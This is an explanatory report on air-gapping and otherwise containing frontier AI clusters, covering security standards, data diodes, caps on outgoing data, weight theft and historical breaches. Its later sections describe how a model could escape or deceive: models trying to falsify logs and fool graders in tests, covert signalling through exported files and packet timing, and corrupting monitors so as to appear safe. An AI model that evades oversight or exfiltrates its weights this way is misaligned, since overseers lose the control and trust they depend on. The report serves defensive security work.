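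Staff copy the files onto an approved storage device and carry it to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. There, detection software scans the questions for poisoned examples and hidden instructions, and the library for malicious code and text that could deceive an AI reviewer. The thresholds are stricter for training data and infrastructure code than for other material. If the software detects something suspicious or the result is inconclusive, it quarantines the file and a human reviews it.

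The draft is not quite consistent about whether a person must review files that raise no alarm. Its overview implies that a person reviews all incoming data, but the detailed rule requires human review only for quarantined data. The difference matters a lot for a company that imports terabytes of text, since no staff could read it all.

Screening is the weakest check on this route. Thiergart and colleagues write that the best available detection is insufficient against sophisticated attackers and that the problem needs research breakthroughs. In the meantime, they advise companies to record which detector version examined each file, so that staff can rescan old files when detection improves. Rescanning could reveal a poisoned dataset, though possibly long after a model has been trained on it.

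Once the files pass, the transfer mechanism admits them to the SL5 Network. The researcher installs the plotting library on a confined machine outside the enclave, where it needs no further approval. A tool for examining the model's internal activity would need more approval, because it has to work directly on the weights. Security staff would test it, the company would sign it, and the AI chips would run it only if the signature was valid. Two people, at least one of them a top-level custodian, would have to authorise any privileged operation on the weights.

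To run the experiment, the researcher leaves their phone outside, goes through the mantrap with an escort and sits down at a wired terminal. A script sends the questions to the model in the enclave. The answers to a few thousand questions total a few megabytes, so they fit within the cap on the link back. The script marks them, and the library draws the chart.

Draft version 0.1 limits what can leave an enclave and has companies watch for hidden data, but it sets no procedure for taking results, such as the chart, out of the SL5 Network. RAND set one in 2024. Several people had to review and approve anything that left its isolated network, on paper or on a disk. The data had to be encrypted and stored on a device that was easy to destroy and could hold at most about a hundredth of the weights. No more than 50 gigabytes in total could leave in a month.

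The monthly limit of 50 gigabytes would hardly affect charts, since it allows half a million of them at 100 kilobytes each. The reviewers' time would run out much sooner. If 200 researchers each took out one chart per working day, the reviewers would have to make about 4,000 decisions a month, whereas RAND expected removals to be rare. Reviewers also can't tell by looking at a chart whether its image file hides a password or the essential lines of an algorithm, so copying a few numbers out by hand would be safer than releasing the file.

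Most charts would probably never leave the Red Zone. Colleagues with access could view them from another Red Zone office, and the company would take out only the few results that someone outside needed.

### RAND, NIST and Guillotine

The SL5 draft is based on RAND's 2024 benchmark, which is stricter in several ways. The benchmark would require all software to come from the company itself or from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community. That would rule out the open-source libraries on which AI research depends. Armed guards would protect the site, and staff would inspect every device frequently, perhaps weekly, for drill holes and swapped cables. Engineers could not plug in an outside device to repair a broken system. The SL5 task force worked closely with AI companies and wanted to keep research fast, which probably explains why its draft allows unreviewed code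 in the outer network.

RAND also proposed storing the weights in tamper-proof hardware as an alternative to the isolated network. The hardware could run and adjust a model but would have no function for outputting the weights. RAND knew of nobody who had built such a device for AI.

One of RAND's less demanding ideas, from SL4, would be useful on any isolated cluster. Staff place a program inside the protected area that constantly tries to copy itself and contact the internet, so that they learn of a route out before an attacker uses it. Such a program might have found OpenAI's faulty DNS server in September, but it would have been less likely to find the unreported flaws in the package service, which took capable agents some effort.

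NIST published its own draft in July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management. The typical data centre they describe is connected to outside networks and uses machines called data transfer nodes to move large datasets in and out under monitoring. They say that high-security sites can limit the speed of their gateways, and that protecting sensitive training data sometimes requires an air gap. The draft leaves the building, the staff and most supply-chain questions to separate work, so it cannot serve as a plan for physical containment.

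The servers' management network is easy to forget when isolating a cluster. Each server contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators remotely restart the machine, change its start-up settings and replace its firmware. These controllers have their own network and keep working whatever the main operating system does. If a company cut its cluster off from the internet but left the management network open for remote support, the cluster would not be air-gapped.

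A third design, proposed in *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), is meant mainly to contain a model. It is a new kind of hypervisor, the software that creates and controls virtual machines. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor shares a processor with the programs it controls, and a program can learn about the hypervisor from small differences in timing. Guillotine gives the model its own processor cores and memory, with no wiring from them to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor can still pause the model, read its memory or switch off its power. The model can use a network, a disk or a graphics chip only by sending a request to the hypervisor.

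The design then adds physical fail-safes in six levels of isolation. The model runs normally at the first level and with extra restrictions or logging at the second. The third closes all the model's channels but leaves the power on so that staff can examine it. The fourth switches everything off and disconnects the cables. The fifth damages the cables, so that someone has to replace them before the model can run again, and the sixth destroys the installation by fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse.

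Seven administrators control the isolation levels. Three of them can agree to tighten the isolation, but five must agree to loosen it, which makes it harder for a model to escape by persuading a few people. The hypervisor and the control console also exchange regular signals, and if the signals stop, the system disconnects itself.

Guillotine therefore uses the air gap only in an emergency. This disrupts daily work less, but containment then depends on noticing the danger in time, and Mickens and colleagues leave the detector of misbehaviour largely unspecified. OpenAI's experience in June is discouraging, since its monitoring raised an alarm and its staff decided to carry on. Burning down a data centre would also achieve little if the model had already copied itself elsewhere. The design needs custom processors and covers only models that have finished training.

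| Design | Main threat | Usual connection to outside networks | Buildings and staff | Activities covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL5 benchmark, 2024 | Theft of weights by the most capable states | None, except for weights in production use | Armed guards; frequent inspections; nobody works alone | Training, research and use |
| SL5 draft, 2026 | Theft and sabotage by the same states | None; encrypted links between the company's own sites | SCIF-style rooms; escorts; five levels of vetting | Training, research and internal use |
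| NIST draft, 2026 | Many kinds of attack on data centres | Connected through monitored gateways | Left to separate work | Training and services to users |
| Guillotine, 2025 | A model that tries to escape | Connected until someone or something raises an alarm | Seven administrators; switches that cut cables or destroy the site | Use after training |

### AI on classified networks

Governments already run advanced AI models on isolated networks. The best-known case is Venado, a supercomputer with Nvidia chips at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. It started in 2024 as a machine for open science. In its first year, researchers used it to study materials, DNA and the resilience of the electricity grid, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site.

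On 30 January 2025 OpenAI announced an agreement to install one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado (Axios, *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*, 2025), and said it would do so with Microsoft. Los Alamos moved the machine to a classified network early that year, and by late August it was running OpenAI's o3 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). ExecutiveGov lists the ageing of plutonium and safeguards against biological threats among the new subjects studied on it. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories share the machine, according to NNSA (2025), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons.

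The case shows that a private company will let its weights run on a network it does not control, and that scientists find a model useful even without internet access. It is less clear how close Venado comes to a strict air gap, because classified networks are separate from the public internet but can link many sites and buildings. Venado has users at three laboratories, so its network may resemble the multi-site SL5 Network more than a single sealed room.

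Los Alamos presumably follows the general pattern for updates that Shakudo describes, in which staff check a new model and carry it in on approved media, much like the researcher's plotting library. Until they do, the system keeps using the old version.

### Running a finished model and training a new one

Venado is a precedent for running a model that OpenAI had already trained elsewhere. That work is much easier to isolate than AI research. The weights come in once, users send questions and get answers, and the software can stay the same for months. Updates are occasional, and staff can plan them.

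A finished model needs preparation before it will work offline, because AI software contacts outside services by default. Common examples, according to the blog tianpan.co (2026), are downloading models from Hugging Face, sending performance data to a monitoring company, using a hosted model to grade answers and posting alerts in a chat channel. Installation scripts can also go online without the user noticing. The blog suggests blocking all outgoing connections on a test system and seeing what breaks, then building a local replacement for each service.

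A training cluster needs many more such replacements, and they have to keep up with the research. Engineers change the training code constantly, and in a weight enclave they would have to test and sign each change before it could run. New data arrives throughout a project and has to pass through staging. Thousands of chips exchange results while some fail. If the chips are spread over several buildings, the rule against linking enclaves applies. Models in training also practise on tasks, many of which involve running code the model has just written. Under the SL5 draft, that code runs outside the enclave.

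No frontier developer appears to have trained a model under these conditions. OpenAI's offline training environment of October 2026 is the nearest public example, but it kept its connections to outside services. In March the SL5 Task Force was still asking whether chips with the required security features would be ready in time, and whether the checks it wants on signed code were feasible for training.

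## One-way data transfer and limits on outgoing data

Staff can carry files across an air gap by hand, but this is slow, and any device that delivers a file to an isolated machine can also take data out. A data diode replaces these devices with a permanent one-way link. According to *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026), the main users are governments, which use diodes between networks with different levels of secrecy, and nuclear power plants.

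### How an optical diode works

An ordinary fibre-optic link has two strands of glass, one for each direction, with a light source at one end of each strand and a detector at the other. An optical diode has only the strand from sender to receiver. The receiver's detector cannot transmit, even if an attacker has complete control of the receiving machine. A firewall cannot guarantee one-way transfer in this way, because an attacker who takes it over can rewrite its rules.

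Story and den Besten built a data diode for about $70. They used two media converters, small boxes that turn electrical network signals into light and back, and a splitter that divides a beam between two fibres. One fibre from the splitter went to the receiver. The other looped back to the sending converter, because Ethernet equipment will not transmit until it detects a signal from the other end. They covered the receiver's unused transmitter with electrical tape.

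Some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000. Governments want independent evidence that a device is one-way, which a taped-over port does not provide. The New Zealand Information Security Manual's *Diodes* (2025) requires agencies to use a "high assurance" diode for any one-way gateway into a network classified CONFIDENTIAL or above. The rule does not apply to AI companies, but one that expects attacks by states would presumably want the same grade.

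Even a perfect diode is useless if the two networks have another connection. In Story and den Besten's tests, an ordinary cable also linked the computers so that the sender could control the experiment. That was harmless in a laboratory, but on a real cluster such a cable would let data bypass the diode.

### Sending without acknowledgements

Most internet software relies on the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which needs replies from the receiver. The sender requests a connection and waits for a reply. It then numbers the data it sends, the receiver acknowledges what arrives, and the sender resends anything unacknowledged. A diode blocks the first reply, so the connection never opens. Looking up the receiver's hardware address also requires a reply, so Story and den Besten had to enter the address by hand.

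A simpler protocol, UDP, sends packets (small blocks of data) without waiting for a reply. Engineers can put a relay computer at each end of the diode. The first relay receives data from the source over a normal TCP connection and sends it across the diode by UDP. The second relay opens a new TCP connection to the destination and passes the data on. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), official guidance on linking networks with different levels of secrecy, recommends such a "protocol break" partly because it shields the inner network from malicious traffic.

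UDP does not replace lost packets, and a receiver on a one-way link cannot request retransmission. The simplest remedy is to send everything more than once. Suppose a file fills a million packets, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being lost. If the file is sent once, an average of 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100 packets are lost, and the file almost never arrives complete. If it is sent twice, a packet is missing only when both copies are lost, which has a probability of 0.0001 × 0.0001, or 1 in 100 million. The average loss falls to 0.01 packets, so about 99 in 100 such files arrive complete.

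The calculation is valid only if losses are independent, but Story and den Besten sent terabytes through their diode and found that losses often came in clusters. In their Linux tests of a simple transfer program, 99.99% of lost packets were lost because the receiving program was too slow to empty its buffer, the memory where arriving packets wait. When the buffer is full, the computer discards any packets that arrive, including a second copy sent straight after the first. The rest of the system lost only about one packet in 50 million.

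Their own program, pydiode, therefore sends a block of 100 packets and then repeats the whole block, which puts the two copies of each packet 100 places apart. They tested it on Linux at full speed with one-gigabit transfers. When pydiode sent the data once, 38 of 10,000 transfers failed. When it sent the data twice, none did, but the average time rose from 1.21 to 2.35 seconds. A terabyte sent twice at that rate would take a little over five hours.

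Even with no failures in 10,000 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, and a terabyte takes 8,000 transfers of this size. A company importing large datasets should therefore expect an occasional failure. The last packets of each pydiode transfer contain a checksum, so the receiving side can detect a failure, but it cannot request another copy. Someone on the sending side has to repeat the transfer, or the sender can resend important files on a schedule.

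Another remedy is forward error correction, in which the sender adds repair data that the receiver can use to reconstruct missing packets. The program lidi, from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, adds 2% by default, and 99.29% of its transfers succeeded at that setting. With 50% added, all of them succeeded, and lidi was the fastest of the reliable programs. On a secure cluster, the amount of code may matter more than speed, because the receiving program reads everything that arrives from outside and a flaw in it could let an attacker in. Pydiode has 1,887 lines to review, plus Python's standard library, while lidi has 3,592 lines and relies on almost 890,000 lines of other code.

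### Inward and outward flow

If a diode points inward, data can enter the cluster but cannot leave through that link. The principle comes from a security model that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula published in 1973: if no information can leave a system, its secrets are safe even after an attacker takes control of it. On an AI cluster, this stops attackers from stealing weights over the link and stops a model from using it to act on outside systems.

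If OpenAI's package service had been behind an inward diode, it could not have fetched packages from the internet on request, because a request is outgoing data. A computer outside would have had to send in either a copy of an entire public library or the packages on a list that staff had chosen in advance.

Harmful files can still enter through a one-way link. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) describes an AI terminal that only receives data, for example by satellite broadcast. Srinivasan and Vasu warn that an attacker could use the permitted channel to deliver corrupted model weights in an update, or a file that exploits a flaw in the program that opens it. The terminal therefore has to verify a cryptographic signature before it processes any part of a file. This works well for updates from one known publisher but helps less with a public dataset, because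 the company's staff would be signing text that thousands of strangers wrote.

If the diode points outward, the cluster can send logs, alarms and measurements but cannot receive commands through the link. Nuclear plants can use diodes this way so that engineers elsewhere can read the instruments but nobody can operate the plant from outside. The reasoning comes from the Biba model, a counterpart to Bell and LaPadula's, which holds that less trusted systems cannot corrupt a system that receives nothing from them.

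An outward diode could also protect the records of a model's actions, which OpenAI's models tried to falsify in the July tests. The cluster could copy its logs across the diode to a computer that only adds records. An agent could flood that computer with false entries, but it would struggle to delete a true one and would get no reply showing whether an attempt had worked. But weights could leave through the link as easily as logs.

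### Two diodes in opposite directions

A research cluster has to import data and software and export results. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a two-way system made from a pair of diodes, with separate servers and filters for each direction.

This arrangement preserves some of the benefits of a single diode. A flaw in the import filter does not by itself give an attacker a way to send data out. The New Zealand Information Security Manual explains that separate paths make it much harder to launch an attack and remove information by the same route. Engineers can also tailor the checks to each path, scanning incoming data for malicious code and outgoing data for secrets.

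With a diode in each direction, it is no longer certain that nothing can leave. The Australian guidance lists among its main threats an attacker who sends in malicious software to leak data by the return path. A model could do something similar by hiding a request in an exported result and waiting for an accomplice to hide the answer in the next import. If both transfers are automatic and take seconds, the two diodes amount to a heavily filtered network connection. If a person releases results once a day, each exchange takes at least a day and staff have more opportunity to notice it. The protection then comes mostly from the filters and the delay, and the diodes prevent traffic from bypassing them.

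To protect the filters, engineers can also put an intermediate zone between two diodes, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre calls a "diode sandwich". If both diodes point inward and the zone contains the computer that inspects imports, a malicious file might take over that computer but could not send data back to its author through either link.

According to the guidance, filters can only reduce how much hidden data gets through, because there are practically unlimited ways to conceal a message in a valid file. People are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and they get worse as files become longer or more frequent. Converting files to simpler formats helps, as does taking them apart and rebuilding them with only what the format requires.

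Exporting research results in simple formats leaves much less room for hidden data. A chart saved as a 100-kilobyte image contains 800,000 bits, many of which could change without visible effect. A table of 20 three-digit results has room for only about 200 bits. That is still enough to hide a short password, but hiding as much data as one image might contain would take thousands of such tables.

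The timing of packets can also carry a message. A program might send a packet slightly early to signal a one and slightly late to signal a zero, or it might hide data in spare fields of the packet's header. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway that removes such signals. Devices on every wire would also record a hash, a short code computed from the data, of everything that crosses. An auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the hash. The scheme is meant for auditing the operator of a data centre, but the gateway could also hinder a model that tries to signal through a permitted link.

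The Australian guidance warns that a filtered two-way link is likely to cost much more to run than other systems of similar size. It recommends first checking whether an organisation can share an existing link or transfer less data. A small research cluster with a few imports a week may do better to have careful staff transfer the data on disks.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) outlines a design, built around one-way links, for data centres that run trained AI models (inference). The centres are meant to reach SL5, which RAND now thinks is possible with proven technology. RAND recommends starting on detailed design and prototypes, so its confidence is based on the components, not on a working centre.

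The design divides the centre into strictly separated partitions. Diodes control which way data can move between them, and narrowly defined protocols limit which messages may pass. For example, a centre might receive users' questions in one partition and keep the model's weights in another, so that a flaw in the program that reads questions would not expose them.

RAND wants engineers to verify these protocols formally, which means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification for every possible input, rather than testing it on a sample of inputs. Such proofs are much easier for small systems, which helps explain why RAND asks for minimal, purpose-built features from the overall concept down to the circuits. A proof covers only the properties in the specification. If engineers leave out timing, they might prove that no message ever contains the weights and still overlook a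 leak through the timing of messages.

The software does not change, so attackers cannot get in through frequent updates. This also keeps the proofs valid, since a proof about one version of a program may not hold for the next.

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young (2026) list the steps an AI data centre has to perform and cut every unnecessary feature. Their design has custom machines, fixed software, no networking, restricted deliveries and very few people on site. They also accept intermittent service and delayed answers. They compare the result to a factory, and they doubt that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre can achieve as much.

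RAND recommends its centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but acknowledges that limited connections, fixed software and restricted access make them unsuitable for general use. National security is the clearest fit, because many analysts already work on closed networks. Emergency response is a less obvious choice if the service is as slow and intermittent as the one Comer and Young planned.

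Most AI research does not suit such a centre because its code changes constantly. A research organisation could still use one to run a model it no longer needs to modify, and send that model questions from experiments elsewhere. The experiments would need a more flexible cluster, where limiting how fast data can leave may be the best way to protect the weights.

### Limiting the outgoing rate

Transfer time is the size of the data in bits divided by the speed of the link. Two terabytes of weights are 16 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits per second, they would leave in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. If the link were limited to 1 megabit per second, they would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. A 10-megabyte file of results would take only 80 seconds at the lower speed, so a researcher would hardly notice the limit.

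The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires a cap of this kind on all network data leaving a weight enclave. The cap has to be in hardware, because an attacker who controls the network software could raise a limit set in software. It slows a theft even if nobody notices, and it gives monitors months to detect one. The New Zealand manual advises agencies to watch for sudden changes in the volume of data crossing a diode. A careful thief could avoid a sudden change by using a tenth of the link's capacity, but would then need about five years to copy two terabytes.

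A limit can also apply to the total amount of data leaving a data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. This holds only if the count includes every way out, including disks as well as cables. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Anthropic already limits outgoing data to protect its models.

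Caps on outgoing data work only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to cross, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. The weights are easily large enough when people read the outputs. A page of 500 English words is about 24,000 bits, so a link of 1 megabit per second can carry 3.6 million pages a day. It is less clear that they are large enough for automated research, which is the draft's main use case. An AI agent that writes 50 words a second produces about 2,400 bits a second. Ten thousand such agents outside the enclave would need a link of 24 megabits per second, which could carry out two terabytes of weights in less than eight days.

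The draft suggests several ways to keep the outputs small. A company can move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, combine results before sending them, or export only the model's answers without its intermediate reasoning. The most capable model could also send out only the outline of an experiment, for a less capable model outside to carry out.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* extends this idea by proposing that companies compress all their outputs. Text compresses much better than weights do, so a company that does this can set a lower cap on outgoing data. The strongest models would have the strictest limits. They would only answer short questions from a weaker "gateway" model, which would write the full text. This resembles Yampolskiy's yes-or-no proposal, with the gateway added to turn the answers into useful text.

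### Compression, short secrets and harmful outputs

Brown, Rivera and colleagues estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that an attacker could compress model weights to between a sixteenth and a hundredth of their size with little loss of quality. Companies compress models much less because they need the compressed version to run efficiently. A thief can accept a copy that performs badly at first and repair it with further training, which costs far less than training a new model. Brown and colleagues measured performance mainly on small models, so the estimates for a frontier model are uncertain, especially the hundredfold reduction.

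The table shows what this would mean for a two-terabyte model, with two smaller files for comparison.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 megabit per second | Time at 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 terabytes | 185 days | 27 minutes |
| Weights, compressed 16-fold | 125 gigabytes | 12 days | 100 seconds |
| Weights, compressed 100-fold | 20 gigabytes | 44 hours | 16 seconds |
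| Research results | 10 megabytes | 80 seconds | 8 milliseconds |
| Code for a new algorithm | 10 kilobytes | 0.08 seconds | 8 microseconds |

Compression also weakens RAND's 2024 limit of 50 gigabytes a month. Under that limit, an attacker would need more than three years to send out two terabytes of model weights. If the attacker could compress the weights 100-fold, they would fit in less than half of one month's allowance.

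A company can respond by lowering its cap. At 10 kilobits per second, even the most compressed copy would again take 185 days to send, but the 10-megabyte results file would take more than two hours. Brown and colleagues tried training a model so that its weights would be harder to compress, with only modest success. They had better results with a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that can record where and when a copy was made. This helps the company trace a stolen model but does not prevent the theft.

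No practical cap on outgoing data protects a short secret. To make a 10-kilobyte file take 185 days to send, a company would have to slow the link to one bit every 200 seconds, and researchers could then get almost no results out. RAND has written a separate guide to protecting what it calls algorithmic insights, with its own five levels and 44 ways in which an attacker might obtain them. Many insights are scattered across notes and conversations, so a company has to depend on vetting its staff and limiting who knows what.

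Caps are just as weak against harmful content, since instructions for making a weapon can fit into a few kilobytes. On a research cluster, the most dangerous outputs are probably those that someone outside will run or follow. This is a problem for the draft's suggestion that the strongest model send experiment outlines to weaker models. If the strongest model were misaligned, it could use the weaker models to take actions it could not take itself.

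*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends fixed formats for outgoing data and a "one-in-one-out" rule, which requires every outgoing message to match an incoming request. The rule prevents a model from starting an exchange, but the model still determines the content of its answer. Fixed formats restrict this content in numerical results but are much less useful for free text and code. A company that exports code therefore needs to run it first on a confined machine without a network connection and have someone who understands the code read it before anyone runs it elsewhere.

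## How air gaps have been breached and what they cannot protect

An air gap leaves people as the only link between two networks, and the best-documented breaches of isolated networks began with something people carried in.

### The Pentagon and Natanz

In autumn 2008 a worm (a program that copies itself between computers) spread through US military networks, including classified ones. *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010) reports that William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defence, judged it the most significant breach of US military computers up to that time. Someone in the Middle East had used a flash drive to move data from an unclassified network to a classified one. CHDS, a US centre for homeland security studies, quotes Lynn as admitting that until then "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated".

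*Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) describes the worm as a variant of a three-year-old worm that the security company Symantec had rated a very low risk. The Pentagon still needed nearly 14 months to remove it, and it banned removable drives from November 2008 to February 2010. The general in charge of US Strategic Command asked how many computers were on the network and had no answer after more than a month.

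Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence service, but some of the officers who cleaned up the worm doubted this, and it remained unclear whether any secrets had got out. The classified networks had only very thin connections to the public internet, so they were not air-gapped in Shirey's strict sense. Although this partial isolation did not keep the worm out, it may have prevented the worm from reporting back to whoever sent it and leaking secrets.

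Stuxnet, a malicious program, attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and interfered with its centrifuges. Because its purpose was sabotage, it did not need to send data out. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) worked out from inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the peak number installed. They thought Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but could not rule out badly made parts. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so they inferred that the program had arrived on a removable drive.

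Langner (2013) concluded in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that the attackers had targeted the plant's contractors, whose security was much weaker. The contractors unknowingly carried Stuxnet in on laptops and USB drives. In August 2010 Iran blocked the connections the attackers used to follow and adjust the campaign, but Stuxnet kept working because its makers had designed it to run without outside control. An attacker who wanted to ruin a training run on an isolated AI cluster would likewise need only a way to get malware in.

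The air gap at Natanz did not stop Stuxnet, and Langner is scathing about people who recommend air gaps as the remedy for such attacks. But he also says that the attackers needed a state's resources for intelligence, infiltration and testing. An air gap that takes such resources to breach will stop most attackers, though not the states that SL5 is meant to resist.

### The published counts

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared the 17 sets of malicious tools then publicly known to target air-gapped networks. All of them used USB drives to move data in or out and did some spying. Four had come to light in the first half of 2020. According to SecurityWeek, ESET counted only tools that set up an offline channel between the isolated network and the attacker, and all of them targeted Windows computers.

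The figure of 17 is a poor guide to how often air gaps fail, because nobody knows how many isolated networks exist or how many attacks on them failed. It also leaves out employees who copy files and any tools that nobody has found. Discovery can be slow. The oldest sample dates from 2005 but was not publicly described until 2014, as SecurityWeek also notes. Someone submitted an early version of Stuxnet to a public malware database in 2007, and the antivirus industry took about six years to recognise it. The Windows finding probably reflects the computers that embassies and ministries use, so it should not much reassure the owners of AI clusters, which mostly run Linux.

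ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a spying group that attacked isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019. Between May 2022 and March 2024, the group repeatedly targeted a government body in an EU country with a new toolset. ESET considered it unusual for one group to build two such toolsets in five years, because breaching an isolated network takes far more resources than breaching a connected one. Park's *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the security company Zscaler discovered that a group backed by North Korea had also built tools for air-gapped networks.

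### Carried media

The evidence of real attacks is strongest for removable media. To block this route, ESET recommends removing or disabling USB ports wherever possible and cleaning every drive before it goes into an isolated machine. Administrators can also stop programs from running off a drive, and should regularly check the isolated computers for malware.

Such precautions recently failed in Japan's army. Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, reports that the army received eight USB drives during earthquake relief in March 2024. Six carried a virus. The army required staff to scan external drives on receipt and during use, but the virus still got into a closed network that holds classified information. More than 50 computers had been connected to the infected drives, and nearly half of those handled classified data.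 The army discovered the infection in February 2025, after a soldier reported that his computer was slow.

Spies usually want documents, which are small. A two-terabyte set of weights would be much harder to take out unnoticed. But Brown and colleagues consider hundredfold compression possible, and if it works on a frontier model, the compressed weights would fit on an ordinary USB stick.

### Insiders

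The usual defences against insiders are vetting, close monitoring and requiring two people to be present. The best evidence of insiders breaching an air gap again comes from Natanz, although accounts differ on who carried Stuxnet in. In 2019 two journalists reported that a mechanic at a front company had done it for the Dutch intelligence service, and they believed he was Iranian. Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program* contrasts this with a 2024 investigation by the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, which named a man who worked in Dubai for a company serving Iran's oil and gas industry.

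Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation* notes that, according to de Volkskrant, the agent may not have known what he was planting. If so, he was more like Langner's contractors than a conventional saboteur. The two-person rule is weak against this kind of insider, because a second employee who also believes a file is harmless will let it through.

There is less public evidence of insiders deliberately stealing from air-gapped networks, but such theft does happen at AI companies. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart mentioned a Google engineer who had left with more than 500 documents about chip design. She also said that US government clearances take too long for the AI industry to rely on, so companies would need another vetting system.

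### Compromised suppliers

An attacker can also tamper with a product before it reaches the isolated network. This appears to have happened with the Japanese drives, which were already fakes when the army received them. In an earlier case described in *Unraveling Shadows* (2024), people who had attended a scientific conference in Houston received infected discs of the proceedings by post. Another spying group tampered with a type of secure USB drive made by a South Korean defence company, according to Unit 42's *Tick Group Weaponized Secure USB Drives to Target Air-Gapped Critical Systems*. Unit 42 calls the technique uncommon.

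These cases show that attackers can get in through suppliers, but all of them involved storage media, not servers or AI chips. To guard against altered hardware, the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues tells companies to keep lists of approved manufacturers, buy from several suppliers where they can, and test components for signs of counterfeiting or tampering. Inspectors can find a part that should not be there by comparing an X-ray of the device with one of a trusted device, but an X-ray would not show a malicious change to the software stored inside a legitimate part.

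### Physical emissions

Computers can leak data through sound and heat, as well as through the radio signals and power fluctuations that Red Zone shielding blocks. *Mind The Gap* (2024) describes a field of research on getting data out of isolated networks in these ways. Researchers in laboratories have sent about 1,000 bits per second using only software on an ordinary machine, and millions of bits per second using purpose-built devices.

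There is little public evidence of real attacks that use a receiver near the building to pick up signals from air-gapped computers. Every toolkit in ESET's survey used USB drives instead, perhaps because they don't require a nearby receiver. Governments do pay for shielded rooms, presumably because their own agencies take the threat seriously.

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from an institute that studies AI risk, argues for limiting leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. The limit comes from a theorem in information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

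C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the most bits per second a channel can carry, B is the bandwidth in hertz, S is the signal power and N is the noise power. Shielding lowers S, and a jammer raises N. Limiting a one-gigahertz band to 1,000 bits per second requires noise about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. The shielded rack enclosures in the SL5 draft would bring the channel much closer to that ratio.

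MIRI estimates that shielding, jammers, sensors and similar equipment would add less than 1% to the cost of a cluster if the owner could tolerate a leak of a few thousand bits per second. This is a rough estimate from three weeks of research, and it may not apply to a company guarding secrets, which loses if a single leak succeeds. It concerns inspectors checking whether a data centre's operator obeys a treaty, where the operator loses if it is caught once.

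At 5,000 bits per second, a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years to leak, but a 10-kilobyte file of code would take 16 seconds. Like a speed cap on a network cable, this limit protects large models but not small files.

### Tests, monitors and hardware inside the gap

All four routes cross the boundary, but the objection Babcock and colleagues raised in 2017 concerns the tests, monitoring systems and hardware inside it.

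The tests matter most, because a company uses them to decide whether to connect a model to the outside world. If a model can make itself look safe, its developers will release it, so it does not have to break out. OpenAI's models attempted a mild version of this in July, when they tried to alter records and deceive automatic graders, and an air gap would not have hindered them.

Stuxnet's attack on Natanz is a precedent for software deceiving the monitoring. In one of its two kinds of attack, the program gave the control system recorded readings from normal operation, so the operators saw no sign of trouble on their screens. This did not require crossing the air gap again. Babcock and colleagues therefore want boundaries inside the container as well as around it. These would prevent an AI from identifying or switching off its tripwires, the automatic checks that shut it down when it behaves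 dangerously.

Lasting changes to hardware, such as a hidden copy of the model, can survive the end of an experiment. At Natanz, engineers could clear an infected controller only by reloading its software from a computer they knew to be clean, and even the attackers had no way to stop the program. Similarly, deleting a dangerous model from an AI cluster might not be enough, and staff might have to reload or replace the built-in software of every machine it had used. The leftovers that helped a later OpenAI model in July were only files in shared storage, which are much easier to remove.

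An air gap is still useful despite this objection, because a model that has corrupted its monitors still has no network cable through which to contact an outside server. But the air gap protects the outside world only while staff keep the model behind it, and they will rely on those monitors and tests when deciding whether to keep it there.

### People who read the output

Researchers isolate a model to study it, so someone has to read what it writes. Babcock and colleagues recommend looking for every place where an AI could leave a message for staff who have no training in the risks. They would also keep some facts from the AI because it could use them to manipulate people. Even an alarm might need to omit the details of what triggered it, in case they contain a message from the AI.

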